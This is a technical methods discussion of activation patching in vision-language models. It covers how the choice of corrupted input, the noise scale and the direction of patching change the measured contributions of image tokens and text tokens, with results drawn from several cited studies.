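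As a control, they pasted states from a different clean picture with a different correct answer. Their score is the share of valid answers when the states come from the matching picture minus the share when they come from the unrelated one, which excludes effects that any clean picture would produce. Their text group contains every position outside the image.

| Items in the picture | Layer | Image positions | Text positions | All positions |
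|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.960 | no positive effect | about 0.96 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.374 | 0.364 | 0.879 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.670 |

Testing only layer 0 would suggest that only the image positions matter, while testing only layer 24, about two-thirds of the way through the network, would show almost no difference between image and text positions with four items. The text score at layer 0 had to be close to zero because almost no information from the image had reached the text positions. At layer 24, the image and text scores add up to less than the score for all positions, much as in Qwen2-VL-7B. Some answers recover only when both groups of positions hold the clean states.

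Their full patch recovers 87.88 percent of the four-item answers at layer 24 but only 3.03 percent at layer 27, even though patching every position should reproduce the donor's first token at any layer. Tokens generated after the first still attend to the corrupted image in the layers below the patch, and a later patch leaves more of these layers. The color experiment probably avoids this problem because its answers are one word long.

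Bhutani and colleagues measure this dependence on depth by finding the layer where restoring the image positions stops working and the layer where restoring the text positions starts working. They call the distance between these layers the width of the redundancy band. Within the band, restoring either the clean image states or the clean text states alone can recover the answer. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the donor runs put the image first and the recipient runs put the question first. Patching donor states into the recipient runs corrects wrong answers only in a narrow range of middle layers, with little effect before layer 17.

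### Different tasks, different streams

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* compares three tasks within one model, Qwen3-VL-4B: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (spatial relations), and saying where an object is in the picture (localization). For each task, the researchers generated pairs of pictures with colored shapes on a white three-by-three grid, changing only the shape or its position within each pair. They also used photographs. For spatial relations and localization, they flipped a photograph horizontally so that "left" became "right", and for recognition they paired photographs of different objects.

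The researchers patched the image positions, the words of the question and the last position separately, and did not patch the template tokens.

In the first test, the researchers pasted in the donor's text states at every layer and left the image states unchanged. The text and image states then supported different answers, and the researchers counted how often the model gave the answer supported by the text states.

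| Task | Generated shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localization | 0.0% | 89.9% |

With the same groups and the same kind of patch, the same model appears to rely entirely on images in one row and almost entirely on text in the next. For localization, the result depends on whether the picture is a drawing or a photograph. The researchers suggest that in a crowded photograph the model may first have to find the object, and that it does this at the question tokens.

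Patching one layer at a time shows how the effects change with depth. For spatial relations, patching the image tokens has an effect in early layers. This effect then falls as the effect of patching the text tokens rises, and finally the effect moves to the last position. For recognition, patching the text tokens has no effect at any layer, and patching the image tokens keeps working until the shape information reaches the last position in the later layers. Patching three neighboring layers at once gave the same pattern, so the missing text effect is probably not a result of patching too few layers. It also doesn't mean that the text states lack the shape, since patching them could recover it when noise replaced the competing picture.

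The main pattern holds in other models, with some exceptions. For relations between generated shapes, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL followed the text in 79.5 percent of cases, and the 32B version did so in all cases. InternVL3.5-4B behaved much like Qwen3-VL-4B. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a text effect for localization even with generated shapes. It answered only 28.5 percent of the relation questions about generated shapes correctly, close to guessing. The researchers kept only pairs that a model answered correctly on both sides, so the LLaVA curves for that task may rest on a few lucky answers.

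Asking for the color of a banana is close to recognition, because the model has to report one property of one object. The near-zero text effect in the color experiment is therefore what we would expect from the recognition results, and it may not extend to other tasks. Visual-Counterfact also contains 727 size examples, which ask which of two objects is bigger, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the color examples. Patching the size examples in the same models would test whether comparing objects gives the text positions a larger role. They warn, however, that the models may answer size questions partly from keywords, since asking which object is smaller made the answers much less consistent.

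### Listing the possible answers

The wording of the prompt can change the result even when the pictures and the task stay the same. In the experiments above, the prompt asked for a single word. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* repeats the experiments with a list of the permitted answers, such as "circle, square, star, triangle", at the end of the question.

For recognition with the open prompt, the text patch never changed the model's top answer for the generated shapes, but with the list, patching at several middle layers changed many of these answers to the donor's. Qwen3-VL-4B answered all of these questions correctly in both formats, so difficulty does not explain the difference. The list may have this effect because it gives the model a position for each candidate, where it can compare a word such as "star" with the picture before it answers.

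The list of candidates did not change which stream dominated for relations or localization. Rewording the questions also had little effect. Across four phrasings of the relation question, the model followed the pasted text in 86.5 to 98.0 percent of the cases with generated shapes. Recognition results seem to depend on whether the candidates appear in the prompt. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so a study that patches one of them may find a larger text effect than a study that asks the same questions without listing options.

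### When only the question changes

All these pairs keep the question and change the picture. In the earlier hypothetical case, the researcher who changed only the question got an image score of 0 at every layer. The same thing happens in any causal model that receives the image first:

1. Before the first layer, each image position holds the same encoded patch in both runs, and everything before the image, such as the system message, is also the same.
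2. In the first layer, attention at an image position can read only that position and earlier ones, all of which match. The MLP reads only the position itself. The outputs therefore match too.
3. The second layer starts from matching states, so the same argument applies to it and to every layer after it.

If the image-token vectors are identical in both runs, patching them changes nothing, so every measure of the effect is zero, whether it counts flips, logits or KL divergence. Any difference beyond rounding error is probably due to a mistake in the code. The model may still need the image to answer both questions, even though the patch has no effect.

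Prompt order determines which stream gets this guaranteed zero. If the question comes first, its tokens cannot attend to the image, so changing only the image leaves their states identical at every layer. The image tokens, however, can attend to the question. Abhinandan and colleagues found that placing a question before the image moved the image-token states toward words related to the question, such as "chase" for a question about an adult chasing a child. Patching image-token states between two such runs could therefore transfer information about the question.

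The prefix mask that Beyer and colleagues gave PaliGemma lets image positions attend to the question, so step 2 of the argument fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The image states still match before the first layer but can differ after it, so patching them at a later layer can change the answer by carrying over information from the other question.

| Input that differs | Mask and order | States at image positions | States at question words |
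|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Causal, image first | Differ from the start | Match at the start, can differ later |
| Question | Causal, image first | Match at every layer | Differ from the start |
| Picture | Causal, question first | Differ from the start | Match at every layer |
| Question | Causal, question first | Match at the start, can differ later | Differ from the start |
| Picture | Prefix mask | Differ from the start | Match at the start, can differ later |
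| Question | Prefix mask | Match at the start, can differ later | Differ from the start |

In every row, the stream whose input changed has an advantage in the early layers. This varied-input confound favors the image positions when an experiment changes only the picture and the text positions when it changes only the question.

### Changing each input in turn

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues come close to a balanced design in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026). They asked three models whether a combination of picture and prompt was safe. In one set of pairs, they kept the picture and changed one word of the prompt, for example from standing "behind" a railing to standing "beyond" it. In the other set, they kept the prompt and changed part of the picture, such as a traffic light. They patched the changed positions and the last position separately, at every layer,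 and measured how far the probability of a "safe" verdict moved toward its value in the other run.

In both sets, patching the changed positions worked in early layers and lost its effect with depth, while patching the last position worked in late layers. They recorded the first layer at which patching the last position restored more than half of the difference on average.

| Model | Number of layers | Changed word | Changed picture |
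|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

By this measure, it hardly matters whether the deciding information is in a word or in part of a picture. When the picture changed, patching the key word of the prompt had only a small effect. That result alone would have suggested that text hardly matters, although changing the word could reverse the verdict.

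The two sets are not perfectly matched. Patching the changed word restored nearly the whole difference in early layers, while patching the changed part of the picture generally restored less. But the word patch covered the only position where the two inputs differed. The image patch covered only the edited region, although 46 of the 60 image pairs also differed elsewhere and the image encoder can spread an edit beyond its region. The two sets also used different scenes and differently worded instructions, and only 15 to 36 pairs per model and set met the conditions for patching.

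Researchers can also change both inputs at once if they can tell which information the patch moved. Gandikota and colleagues used pictures of several panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The donor and recipient runs differed in both the panels and the named shape, and the researchers arranged the letters so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different answer. When they patched the colon in layers 23 to 29, the model answered with the letter in the recipient picture at the location selected in the donor run. The patch had moved a location that the model had worked out from the question and the picture together, so it would be misleading to count this as either an image effect or a text effect.

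A researcher could compare the two streams directly by patching one recipient run from two donor runs. The recipient run uses an image with a yellow star on the left and a red star on the right, with the question "What color is the star on the left?" The first donor run uses the mirror image with the same question. The second uses the original image with "left" changed to "right" in the question. Both donor runs produce the answer "red", so the task, the prompt format and the pair of competing answers are the same for both donors. The researcher would patch the image positions, the question words and the last position separately, at the same layers for each donor. A question about something that neither change affects would serve as a control, much as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a question about an edited object with one about an unchanged object.

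Before the first layer, the image patch in the first arm and the text patch in the second would both score 1, so it is more useful to compare how deep into the network each patch remains effective. The text patch in the first arm would also show how much image information has moved into the text positions. The second arm has no matching measurement in a causal model with the image first, because information from the question cannot reach the image positions.

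## Experiments that compare noise with counterfactual images

In the experiments with matched images, the recipient picture always supported a different answer from the donor's, such as "blue" instead of "yellow". Many other studies corrupt the picture with random noise, which removes support for the original answer without supporting another. With the same model and the same kind of question, the choice between matched images and noise can change the measured effect of the text tokens from no recovery to complete recovery.

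### Noise and swapped words in text-only models

Researchers first raised this question in work on text. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the word embeddings in the dataset. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key words for related ones with the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". They then restored activations from the clean prompt and recorded which components had the largest effects.

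One study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the outputs of several neighboring MLPs at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was only a half to a fifth as high, depending on how many layers were restored together. In another task from the same study, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Noise and swapped numbers picked out mostly different attention heads, and the heads found with swapped numbers agreed better with earlier, more detailed studies of the task.

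Swapping inputs can give sharper peaks than adding noise. When GPT-J solved additions and subtractions, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates vectors that don't occur in normal use, which stop later components from working properly. They tested this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, switched the heads' attention to "John" but otherwise left their behavior unchanged. Adding noise to the second "John" split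 their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

A model working normally could also produce this split, because the noise hid which name the sentence repeats and so removed the basis for favoring either one. A second test gives stronger evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of some earlier heads that largely control the name movers. This recovered the entire logit difference after a swap (a restoration score of 1.04) but about half after noise (0.49), even though the restored outputs were the same. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They recommend swaps wherever possible and accept noise where no suitable replacement exists.

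The two corruptions also lower the probability of the right name by different amounts. It averaged 0.48 on clean sentences, 0.13 after noise and 0.03 after a swap. A patch into a swapped prompt has to overcome the model's preference for another answer, whereas the model has no clear preference after noise.

### Swapping pictures instead of words

A picture has no obvious equivalent of a swapped word, so Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used "semantic image pairs" drawn from three labelled image collections. In one collection, every label has a subject, a verb and an object, so they could match a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. The other two provided objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and faces with different emotions. They turned each pair into a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling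 happy or angry?"

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared these image pairs with noise in BLIP, an older vision-language model that brings in the image through cross-attention. They report that *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) added Gaussian noise to the image embeddings and patched MLPs in BLIP's decoder, although the model combines image and text earlier, in its text encoder. They therefore patched the text encoder, using both noise and image pairs. With noise, only the last MLP layers had a noticeable effect, but with image pairs the middle layers did too, much as they did when the researchers swapped words in the question.

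Because BLIP's text encoder has no image positions, all of these patches were applied to text tokens. The depth at which text tokens seemed to hold information about the picture depended on the type of corruption. A researcher using only noise would have placed that information at the very end of the encoder.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that image pairs are more reliable than noise, partly because middle-layer MLPs also mattered in earlier work on factual recall. But that work used Gaussian noise, and the middle-layer peak shrank when Zhang and Nanda swapped words instead, so agreement with it is weak evidence against noise. The similarity between results from swapped pictures and swapped words is a better argument, though it rests on comparing heat maps by eye. The results also cover only questions that BLIP answered correctly, and it gave exactly the right word for only 16 percent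 of the subject-verb-object questions.

The study also shows how hard it is to corrupt images and text equally. In BLIP, patching single attention heads changed the logit difference by up to 20 percent when the picture was corrupt and by 6 percent when the text was, and Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest that BLIP relies more on the picture. In LLaVA, the two effects were about the same size. But replacing the puppy with a goat makes the other listed option correct, while the text corruption replaces both options with wrong ones from another question, so the correct answer no longer appears in the prompt. The researchers did not divide the effects by the total effect of each corruption, so the larger number for pictures in BLIP may only mean that replacing the picture shifted the model's answer more than replacing the text did.

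### Editing one feature at a time

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, object to studies that swap single words in the question but put noise over the whole image. Changing "red" to "green" leaves the rest of the sentence intact, while noise removes the color, the object and everything around it. A difference between the two results could therefore come from the kind of token or from the amount and type of information removed. Wang and colleagues also criticize semantic image pairs, because two photographs of different animals may also have different backgrounds.

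Their alternative is to edit one part of a single photograph:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the question with one changed element, which may be an object, an attribute such as color, or a relation between objects.
2. A segmentation program marks the matching region of the picture.
3. An image editor repaints only that region to fit the new question.

The researchers checked the edited images by hand and discarded about 10 percent because the edit had failed or had spread beyond its region. They kept only examples in which the edit changed the model's answer from right to wrong. Golovanevsky and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs and found flaws such as extra fingers. Edited images are closer to normal input than noise is, but they may not be entirely normal.

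Wang and colleagues applied their edits to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, starting from 12,647 questions. Restoring image tokens had its effect in the early layers, and restoring question tokens had its effect above layer 15. They infer that the models need more layers to process text than to process images. Some of this order was bound to appear because the edits changed only the image. Careful edits solve uneven corruption but do not remove the varied-input confound.

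### The same text states against noise and against a rival picture

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* compares the two baselines directly. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on a picture and a question, and saved the states of the question's words at every layer. They then gave the model an image of uniform random pixels with the same question, pasted in the saved text states, and checked whether the original answer came back. They left the image positions, the template tokens and the last position unpatched. A second version used a black image instead of random pixels.

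| Pictures | Task | Restoration score, noise | Correct answers, noise | Correct answers, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Recognition | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Shapes | Spatial relations | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Shapes | Localization | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | Recognition | 0.82 | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| Photographs | Spatial relations | 1.00 | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Photographs | Localization | 1.00 | 95.8% | 96.7% |

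The surprising results are in the recognition rows. When the recipient image showed a different object, patching in the text states changed none of the answers about shapes and only 3.3 percent of those about photographs. When noise was used instead, the same kind of patch recovered every answer about shapes and 81.9 percent of those about photographs.

The low score for localizing shapes is mostly due to wording. After the patch, the model's top answer was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, so the listed answers "top", "bottom", "left" and "right" received little probability. Among those four, the correct answer always ranked highest. Even with the clean image, the top answer was "center" in 184 cases. With the noise image and no patch, the model always produced the unrelated word "now".

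Pasting clean image states into every layer would score 1 against either baseline, because it recreates the clean run. In the recognition task with shapes, a study that used rival pictures would therefore report 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens, the largest possible asymmetry between the streams. Because of the baseline confound, a study that used noise would report 1 for both and find no asymmetry.

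The gap could have two causes. Noise removes the competing object, and it also gives the model an image unlike its usual inputs. The black image recovered at least as many answers as noise did, which is evidence against a special effect of random pixels. A white image gave 100 percent on shapes and 91.7 percent on recognition in photographs. It is a particularly good control for the shapes because those pictures have white backgrounds, so a white image is almost the same picture with the shape erased. It looks much more normal than noise, yet the text states still determine the answer. The absence of the competing object therefore seems to matter more than the strangeness of the input.

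Another experiment leads to the same conclusion without corrupting the image. The researchers blocked the last position from attending to the image tokens in every layer. Recognition accuracy stayed at 100 percent for shapes and rose by 1.4 points for photographs. The answer must have reached the last position through positions the researchers did not block, either the question's words or the template tokens. When they instead blocked the question's words from attending to the image, accuracy was again unchanged for shapes and fell by only 2.7 points for photographs. Either route can therefore support most of the model's recognition accuracy when the other is blocked.

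### Why a rival picture hides the text effect

Simple addition may explain much of the gap. Suppose the readout position adds the evidence from image tokens and text tokens. In an invented example, the donor picture shows a circle and the rival picture shows a star. Image tokens contribute 6 to the logit difference between "circle" and "star" and text tokens contribute 2, both in favor of the shape shown. A noise image contributes nothing through either kind of token.

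With the donor picture, the difference is 6 + 2 = 8 in favor of "circle". With the star, it is −8, and patching in text states from the circle run changes it to −6 + 2 = −4, so the model still answers "star". With noise, the same patch changes the difference from 0 to 2, and the model answers "circle".

| Recipient picture | Before the patch | After the text patch | Restoration score from logits | Restoration score from probabilities |
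|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | −8 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Noise | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The probabilities are calculated as if "circle" and "star" were the only possible answers. In both rows, the text tokens supply a quarter of the evidence, and the score from logits reflects that. The final answer and the score from probabilities make the text tokens look almost useless in the first row and very effective in the second.

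The scores in the real experiment come from probabilities, so they are consistent with this account. The researchers instead describe a model that falls back on the text route when the direct route is unavailable. A model that always adds both sources would produce the same pattern. Computing the scores from logit differences for both baselines would help separate these explanations. The restoration score for text would be about the same for both baselines if the model simply adds the sources, but higher with noise if it reroutes.

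Results from conflicting inputs support the additive account, although they come from a study of behavior in which nobody patched anything. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, showed four models a picture and a written passage that supported different answers. They measured how strongly each model favored an answer with only the passage, with only the picture and with neither. From these measurements they predicted its choice when it had both, using

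preference = *b*(T) · text evidence + *b*(V) · image evidence + prior preference

where *b*(T) and *b*(V) are fixed weights for each model and dataset. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variation in three models and 69 percent in Gemma 3, on combinations of damaged text and damaged pictures that had played no part in fitting it. Letting the two kinds of evidence interact hardly improved the predictions. The text evidence here came from a passage with its own content, whereas the text states in the patching experiment held information from a picture, so the parallel is only suggestive.

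If the model roughly adds the evidence from image and text tokens, a counterfactual image tests whether the text evidence outweighs the image evidence, while noise tests whether the text evidence is enough to decide the answer by itself. Neither baseline then measures how much the model depends on text tokens in ordinary use. The text evidence may be enough to decide the answer alone and still be outweighed by the image evidence, and it would be wrong to summarize either result as "text tokens have no effect".

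### How strong three standard deviations are

Researchers also have to choose how strong the noise is, and they commonly use three standard deviations. That setting is ambiguous unless they state which vectors they computed the standard deviation from. Zhang and Nanda used word vectors. Liu and colleagues, in a May 2026 study of false object reports, computed it from the image tokens of each picture separately and added the noise to all image tokens before the first layer.

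Suppose that the entries of a token's vector average about zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Noise with a standard deviation of 3σ then gives a signal-to-noise ratio, in terms of power, of

σ² / (3σ)² = 1/9

The noisy vector is about √10, or 3.2, times as long as the original, and its cosine similarity to the original is about 0.32. Models rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer processes them, so the original content has only about a third of its usual strength in the layer's input.

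Now suppose that σ is 1 for text tokens and 5 for image tokens. These values are again invented.

| Source of σ | Noise added to both | Signal-to-noise ratio, text | Signal-to-noise ratio, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 3 | 1/9 | 25/9, or about 2.8 |
| Image tokens | 15 | 1/225 | 1/9 |

In the first row, the text is badly damaged, but the image tokens still point in nearly their original direction (cosine similarity 0.86). A researcher who read both rows as "3σ noise" would conclude that corrupting the text matters far more in one experiment than the other.

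Giving each stream its own σ makes the signal-to-noise ratio equal for each individual token, but the noise may still damage one stream more than the other. A large red car may cover 100 image tokens. If an attention head averages over them and the noise is independent at each one, averaging cuts the noise power by a factor of 100, and the ratio rises from 1/9 to 100/9, or about 11. The word "red" in a question occupies one position, so its noise can't be averaged out in this way. The same setting would then erase the word but leave the car's color readable.

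Liu and colleagues measured accuracy after adding the noise and found that it fell to about 50 percent in all five of their models, which is chance level for yes-or-no questions. This makes their noise setting defensible for images. They did not corrupt the text, and they restored whole attention and MLP components rather than one stream at a time, so their study makes no comparison that unequal noise could distort. Anyone who reuses the setting on the words of a question would have to repeat the accuracy check.

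Results from Liu and colleagues show another consequence of using noise. They asked models whether a picture contained an object that was absent, and separated correct answers from false reports of the object. On correctly answered questions, restoring some components, which they call the grounding pathway, pushed the models toward the correct answer, with average effects from +0.13 to +1.59 across models. On false reports, restoring the same components pushed toward the wrong answer, with averages from −1.08 to −0.07. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that these components have come to carry the model's false belief.

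Part of this reversal follows from the setup. When the model makes a false report, the clean run gives the wrong answer, so restoring its states should usually move the noised run toward that wrong answer. How far it moves also depends on what the model guesses from the noised input, which adding noise does not determine. A counterfactual picture, such as the same scene with the object added, would give the corrupted run a known answer and make the direction of each effect easier to interpret.

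### Matching corruptions by the damage they do

Researchers can match corruptions by their effect on the model instead of matching noise by its standard deviation. Bhutani and colleagues did this for blur, noise and low light in a November 2026 study. For each model and benchmark, they tried four severities of each corruption on 200 questions and chose the mildest one that lowered accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. If none did, they kept the strongest and marked it as missing the threshold.

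They then measured the drop on the full set of questions and counted a condition as matched if

drop + 1.645 × standard error ≥ 15 points

Of 57 combinations of model, benchmark and corruption, 47 passed. The rule is lenient, so "matched" here means only that the damage was not clearly too small. A drop of 12 points with a standard error of 2 passes, because 12 + 3.3 is just above 15. There is no upper limit, though the researchers flagged the single drop of more than 30 points.

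With damage matched in this way, the type of corruption made little difference. The layer at which restoring the image tokens stopped working varied by at most 1.44 layers between blur, noise and low light on the MMBench benchmark, and by at most 1.10 on GQA. Stronger damage did not shift this layer noticeably either, within the tested range. These results apply to partial damage to an image but not to a comparison between noise and counterfactual images, because all three corruptions degrade the same scene and none adds a competing object.

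The same procedure could match the damage done to images and text. A researcher would damage the image until accuracy fell by 15 points, separately damage the text until accuracy fell by the same amount, and then patch. Barua and colleagues show why fixed settings would not be enough. They blurred images and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of the words in the passages. On scanned documents, a two-pixel blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's, but on photographs its preference changed much more gradually. The more either input was damaged, the more the model favored the other, so a study that damaged images more than text would make the model seem to trust text.

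Accuracy is an imperfect measure of damage, because a correct answer can be a guess. When Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image states with those of a plain gray image at the first layer, the models kept 3 to 36 percent of their correct answers on MMBench and 4 to 81 percent on GQA. When many answers stay correct without the image, a 15-point drop in accuracy may require destroying most of the visual information. Less damage to the text may cause the same drop, since it can also obscure the question. Matching damage by the fall in the correct answer's logit difference would detect changes that leave the chosen answer the same, but it would not remove this difference between image and text damage.

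### Questions that only noise can answer

Noise is more practical because it works on any picture, whereas a counterfactual needs a second picture with the same number of tokens and a known, different answer. Bhutani and colleagues, for example, could not run their restoration experiment on 543 real low-light photographs from the ExDark dataset, which has no matching bright versions. They used states from a gray image instead, which addresses a somewhat different question.

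Requiring each image to have a counterfactual partner can also shrink and bias a sample. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tested recognition in photographs on only 61 counterfactual pairs, because the model had to name both objects correctly. The noise test required only one correct answer and had 144 examples. The difference in examples could therefore explain some of the gap between 3.3 and 81.9 percent, although the gap was even larger on the generated shapes, where the model answered everything correctly.

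The more basic advantage is that noise removes everything the picture contributes. A counterfactual pair tests only the feature that changes, so patching between the yellow and blue bananas cannot show whether the text tokens have picked up the fruit's shape or position. Patching into a run with a strongly noised or blank image can show this if the question is about shape or position.

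## Algebra and experiments on the direction of patching

Most of the experiments so far patched clean states into a corrupted run. Patching corrupted states into a clean run instead can make two important streams look irrelevant, or make two streams look essential when neither is sufficient. In one common design, however, patching the image in one direction is the same experiment as patching the text in the other direction.

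### Sufficient states and necessary states

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the two directions with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it detects both words. In the corrupted run, random words replace the original two.

Denoising shows which clean states are sufficient to bring back "Prize", and only the neuron's state is sufficient. Repairing the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", so the neuron still doesn't respond. Noising shows which clean states are necessary, and those of the head, the neuron and both word vectors are all necessary.

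The neuron passes the first test because its saved value already depends on the head and both words. Text states in a vision-language model have the same advantage because they contain information already transferred from the image. If pasting in clean text states at layer 20 restores the answer, clean image states were not needed at that layer, though they may have been essential at layer 5.

### Four patches and two mixed states

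Heimersheim and Nanda also describe two simple ways components can combine, and both apply to the yellow and blue bananas. In an OR model, the answer is "yellow" if either the image states or the text states come from the yellow banana. In an AND model, it is "yellow" only if both do. The clean run uses the yellow banana, and an effect of 1 means the patch restores "yellow" when denoising or removes it when noising.

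| Patch | Image states | Text states | Effect in OR model | Effect in AND model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise image | Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise text | Corrupted | Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Noise image | Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 |
| Noise text | Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who only noises the OR model would conclude that neither stream matters. So would one who only denoises the AND model.

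The four patches produce only two combinations of states. Bhutani and colleagues show that this holds exactly in their design, where only the image differs between the runs. They divide the sequence into the prefix before the image (P), the image positions (I) and everything after the image (T). The prefix is the same in both runs. At any layer:

1. The clean run has the states [P, I clean, T clean], and the degraded run has [P, I degraded, T degraded].
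2. Noising the image puts degraded image states into the clean run, which gives [P, I degraded, T clean].
3. Denoising the text puts clean text states into the degraded run, which also gives [P, I degraded, T clean].

The remaining layers receive identical vectors, so they produce identical outputs. If a paper using this design reports that image states stop being necessary at layer 12 and that text states become sufficient at layer 12, it is reporting the same measurement twice, so neither finding is independent evidence for the other.

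The identity also limits what the direction of patching can change. Let *a* be the score with clean image states and corrupted text states, and *b* the score with corrupted image states and clean text states. Both are scaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

| Direction | Effect of image patch | Effect of text patch |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | *a* | *b* |
| Noising | 1 − *b* | 1 − *a* |

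The image effect minus the text effect is *a* − *b* in both rows, so the same stream always ranks first, but the ratio of the two effects can change a lot. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.7, denoising gives effects of 0.9 for the image and 0.7 for the text, which look similar. Noising gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the image seems three times as important as the text.

This result requires the same output measure in both directions, such as the logit difference or the share of clean answers. It can fail if denoising is scored by how often the model returns to the clean answer and noising by how often it switches to the corrupted one, because a patched model may give a third answer.

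The two directions produce the same effects only when *a* + *b* = 1, as in a model that adds the evidence from both streams. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an ADDER gate. They searched for connections in the text-only model GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, and labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the output little. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

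In the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions. If image and text states follow the same pattern, they should look redundant when both hold the banana's color and complementary when each supplies a different part of the answer.

### How direction can reverse the ranking

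The ranking can reverse if some positions that differ between the runs belong to neither group. Suppose a researcher patches the image positions and the question words but never the readout position. Suppose also that clean image states add 4 to the logit difference, clean question words add 1, and a clean readout state adds 1. The question words and the readout state add another 4 if both are clean. The clean run then scores 10 and the corrupted run 0.

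| Direction | Effect of image patch | Effect of question-word patch |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Noising | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Denoising the words recovers only 1 point because the readout state is still corrupted. Noising them causes a 5-point drop because it also removes the joint contribution. The image therefore ranks first under denoising, while the words rank first under noising.

The identity between noising the image and denoising the text fails in this example because the readout state is clean in the first case and corrupted in the second. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* leaves out both the readout position and the template tokens, so the two directions would be separate experiments there. Other designs break the identity too:

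- **Partial token sets.** Noising a few image tokens leaves the rest of the image clean, whereas denoising the text leaves the whole image corrupted.
- **Sublayer outputs.** Replacing the output of an attention or MLP component changes only what that component adds. The rest of the residual stream still comes from the recipient run.
- **Several layers.** Pasting clean text states at every layer keeps the text clean throughout. Noising the image at every layer instead lets the words read the corrupted picture again and again.
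- **Later image input.** Qwen3-VL adds further image features inside layers 0 to 2, as *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) points out. After a patch at the input of layer 0, the model therefore still adds features from the recipient run's own image.
- **Longer answers.** Later answer tokens can attend to states below the patched layer, which come from different runs in the two directions.

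### Repair crossings in seven models

Bhutani and colleagues restored image states and text states separately in seven models, one layer at a time. After matching the damage as described earlier, they used multiple-choice questions from MMBench that a model answered correctly with the clean picture and wrongly with the degraded one. Each model had 61 to 85 such pictures.

At the first layer tested, restoring the image states recovered 92 to 100 percent of the answers, and restoring the text states recovered 1 to 3 percent. At the last layer tested, restoring the image states recovered 0 to 2 percent, and restoring the text states recovered 99 to 100 percent. By the identity, the text figures are also the share of clean answers that survived noising the image.

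These extremes were largely predictable, because text states initially contain no image information and the text group includes the readout position. The location of the change is more informative. The redundancy band begins at the text crossing, where text restoration rises past the halfway point. It ends at the image crossing, which the researchers call the repair limit, where image restoration falls below half of its starting level.

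| Model | Layers | Text crossing | Image crossing | Redundancy band | Gray-image crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 8.71 | 10.03 | 1.32 | 9.25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 12.33 | 14.09 | 1.76 | 10.78 |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 14.10 | 17.38 | 3.29 | 14.44 |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 9.57 | 12.95 | 3.38 | 9.14 |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 22.04 | 26.39 | 4.36 | 21.00 |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 8.57 | 10.56 | 1.99 | 7.68 |
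| Mistral 3.1 | 40 | 13.13 | 15.60 | 2.47 | 11.29 |

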